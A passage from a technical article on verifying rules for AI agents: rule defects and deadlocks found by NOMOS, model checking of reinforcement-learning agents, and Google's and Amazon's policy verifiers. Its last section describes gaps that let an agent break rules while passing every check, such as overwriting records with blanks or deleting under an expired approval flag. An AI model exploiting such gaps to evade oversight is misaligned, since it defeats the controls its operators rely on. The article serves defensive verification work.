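An agent that does nothing complies with any set of bans, so a realizable set of rules may still be useless. Feng and colleagues ask developers to write down behaviour that the rules should allow and then check whether any compliant run contains it. In one example, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and leave the patient within 15 minutes of the call. These rules are consistent, but they prevent the robot from staying with the patient for half an hour.

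Rules for tool calls often fail in this way. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model extract rules from the τ²-bench customer-service policies and then tested whether each rule could work. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 36.7% had a structural defect, as did 13.2% of the 53 for the retailer. These were typical defects:

- **A rule blocks its own release.** "Authenticate the user first" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user, including the two tools that do the authenticating.
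- **Nothing can satisfy the condition.** The airline's tools include none for authentication, so a rule that requires it blocks its tools forever.
- **A rule reads missing information.** Some rules depended on an argument that the tool doesn't take.

A more capable model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

These checks need no solver and take milliseconds, because they only compare the names in each rule with the list of tools. But they examine one rule at a time, and Yu and colleagues built two rules that passed individually but together caused a deadlock, because one blocked the tool needed to satisfy the other. For the data agent, one rule might forbid listing tables without an approval, while another forbids requesting an approval before listing the tables. A program can find such a deadlock by collecting the tools that the agent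 can call at the start, adding those that each call unlocks, and repeating until there are no more to add. The agent can never call a tool that the program hasn't collected by then.

### Does a given agent comply?

Model checking can show whether a particular agent follows a rule, if its developers have its policy and a model of its environment that gives the probability of each outcome. The checker in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* works in three steps:

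1. It computes the policy that maximises the agent's reward.
2. It removes every action that this policy wouldn't choose, leaving only chance events.
3. A program called Storm computes whether the remaining runs satisfy the rule with the required probability.

The model in the largest test had 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Each of the obligations listed took 20 to 25 seconds on a processor from 2011.

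The same checker tests fallback duties from the states that follow a violation. For example, if the drone slips north instead of reaching a checkpoint, it ought to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6. For the data agent, the checker would start from every state after an unapproved deletion and compute the probability that an alert follows in time.

The logic behind this checker defines an agent's obligations as whatever its reward-maximising policy guarantees. Under that definition, a data agent that is rewarded for free storage space could have an "obligation" to delete records. The check is therefore useful mainly for comparing a human-written rule with the behaviour the reward encourages.

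If the check fails, developers can try to correct the policy. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start with the policy most likely to satisfy the rule. Their algorithm then goes through the states one by one and switches to a more rewarding action if the estimated probability of satisfying the rule stays above the required level. They prove that it stops at a policy no single switch can improve, though a better policy may exist.

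The algorithm found the best policy on a problem with four states but got stuck at a worse policy on one with six. Occasional random switches helped it escape, but it reached the best policy for the harder of two rules in at most 42 of 100 trials. Each problem took less than 0.2 seconds, so the tests provide little evidence about larger problems.

The guarantee that every switch preserves compliance looks doubtful. The algorithm estimates the effect of a new action assuming that the agent will follow the old policy afterwards. Suppose the data agent must send an alert and can either send it now or list the tables again, which returns it to the same choice. Under the old policy, the agent would send the alert next time, so listing the tables seems safe. But after the switch, the agent lists the tables every time and never sends the alert. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their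 experiments, and anyone else who uses the method should do the same.

Model checking is currently impractical for an agent built on a language model, because the agent's state includes the whole conversation and nobody has a table of its transition probabilities. Developers can check a simplified model of the agent or test a sample of its runs, but neither proves that the agent itself complies with the rules.

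### What Google's and Amazon's tools check

Commercial tools mostly check the rules that decide whether to allow a single request. In August 2026, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a verifier for CEL, a small language for writing conditions. The verifier uses an SMT solver called Z3 and answers three kinds of question:

- **Are two rules equivalent?** This helps when an AI has rewritten a policy. In Google's example, a rewrite lost a pair of brackets, so a rule meant for production systems also allowed port 443 elsewhere.
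- **Is a condition always true?** A rule intended to cover every port missed those from 81 to 1024. The verifier returned port 81 as a counterexample.
- **Does a policy guarantee a property?** Developers state what to assume and what must then hold.

The third kind suits R1 and R4. Developers would assume that a request to delete production records has no approval and assert that the policy refuses it. Suppose a colleague has put "maintenance agents may do anything to old tables" at the top of the policy, where it takes effect before the approval rule. The verifier would then return a counterexample in which a maintenance agent asks to delete records from an old table without approval.

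If a possible problem depends on a custom function that the verifier can't model, the verdict is "Inconclusive". This avoids false alarms, but developers shouldn't count it as a pass. The verifier also examines nested data only to a depth that the developers set.

*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon tool that checks Cedar policies before deployment and warns about those that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Cedar's analysis can also find permissions that a ban always overrides. It could therefore catch the mistake of writing R1 as a plain ban and R4 as a separate permission, which Cedar's engine would accept without an error.

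Amazon's other tool checks a model's answers against a company's written policy. Language models first turn the policy into variables and SMT rules. The tool then translates each answer several times in parallel and reports it as ambiguous if the translations disagree. Otherwise, a solver compares the translation with the rules. In one example, a chatbot told a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualified for a conventional mortgage. The solver calculated the down payment as 8.57%, below the policy's minimum of 20%, and rejected the answer.

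Amazon reports that more than 99% of the answers the tool marked valid on a benchmark of conditional questions were correct. That figure doesn't measure how many correct answers the tool rejected or marked ambiguous. The tool costs $0.17 per thousand units of up to 1,000 characters, for each policy. It only reports problems, so the application has to handle them.

For the data agent, this tool could check a final report such as "I deleted the table without approval and sent no alert" against R3, but it would be checking only the agent's account of the run. The Cedar and CEL tools can't check R3 as a duty, because they analyse only decisions about requests.

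### Mistakes that pass every check

Solvers treat "del", "appr" and "alert" as symbols without meaning. If the application sets "del" to true only when the agent calls the delete tool, an agent that overwrites every record with blanks breaks no formal rule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't show that a term in a rule means the same as the policy's wording.

Tether reduces this problem by running each command in a sandbox and inferring what it does from its effects on files and the network. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a possible data flow, even if no data passed between them. It can block database queries altogether, but it doesn't track individual queries in this detail, so a ban on deleting records would need another source of facts.

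Proofs also depend on the facts the application supplies. Suppose a field called "approved" stays true after an approval expires. Google's verifier can prove that the policy refuses every request in which the field is false, while the agent keeps deleting records under the expired approval.

A solver can't check whether the rules express what the company wants. Yu and colleagues found an example in a telecom policy that required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them. The rule was still consistent, its condition could be met, and every tool it mentioned existed.

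They caught the mistake by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent that had worked without them. In runs where the agent had completed its task correctly, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition restricted a tool for reactivating phone lines, but it would have refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, so only the payment half of the rule needed fixing.

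Replaying recordings works for rules that apply often, but a fallback rule such as R3 applies only after a violation, and successful runs rarely contain one. To test R3 by replay, developers must first stage a forbidden deletion and decide for themselves what the agent should have done next.
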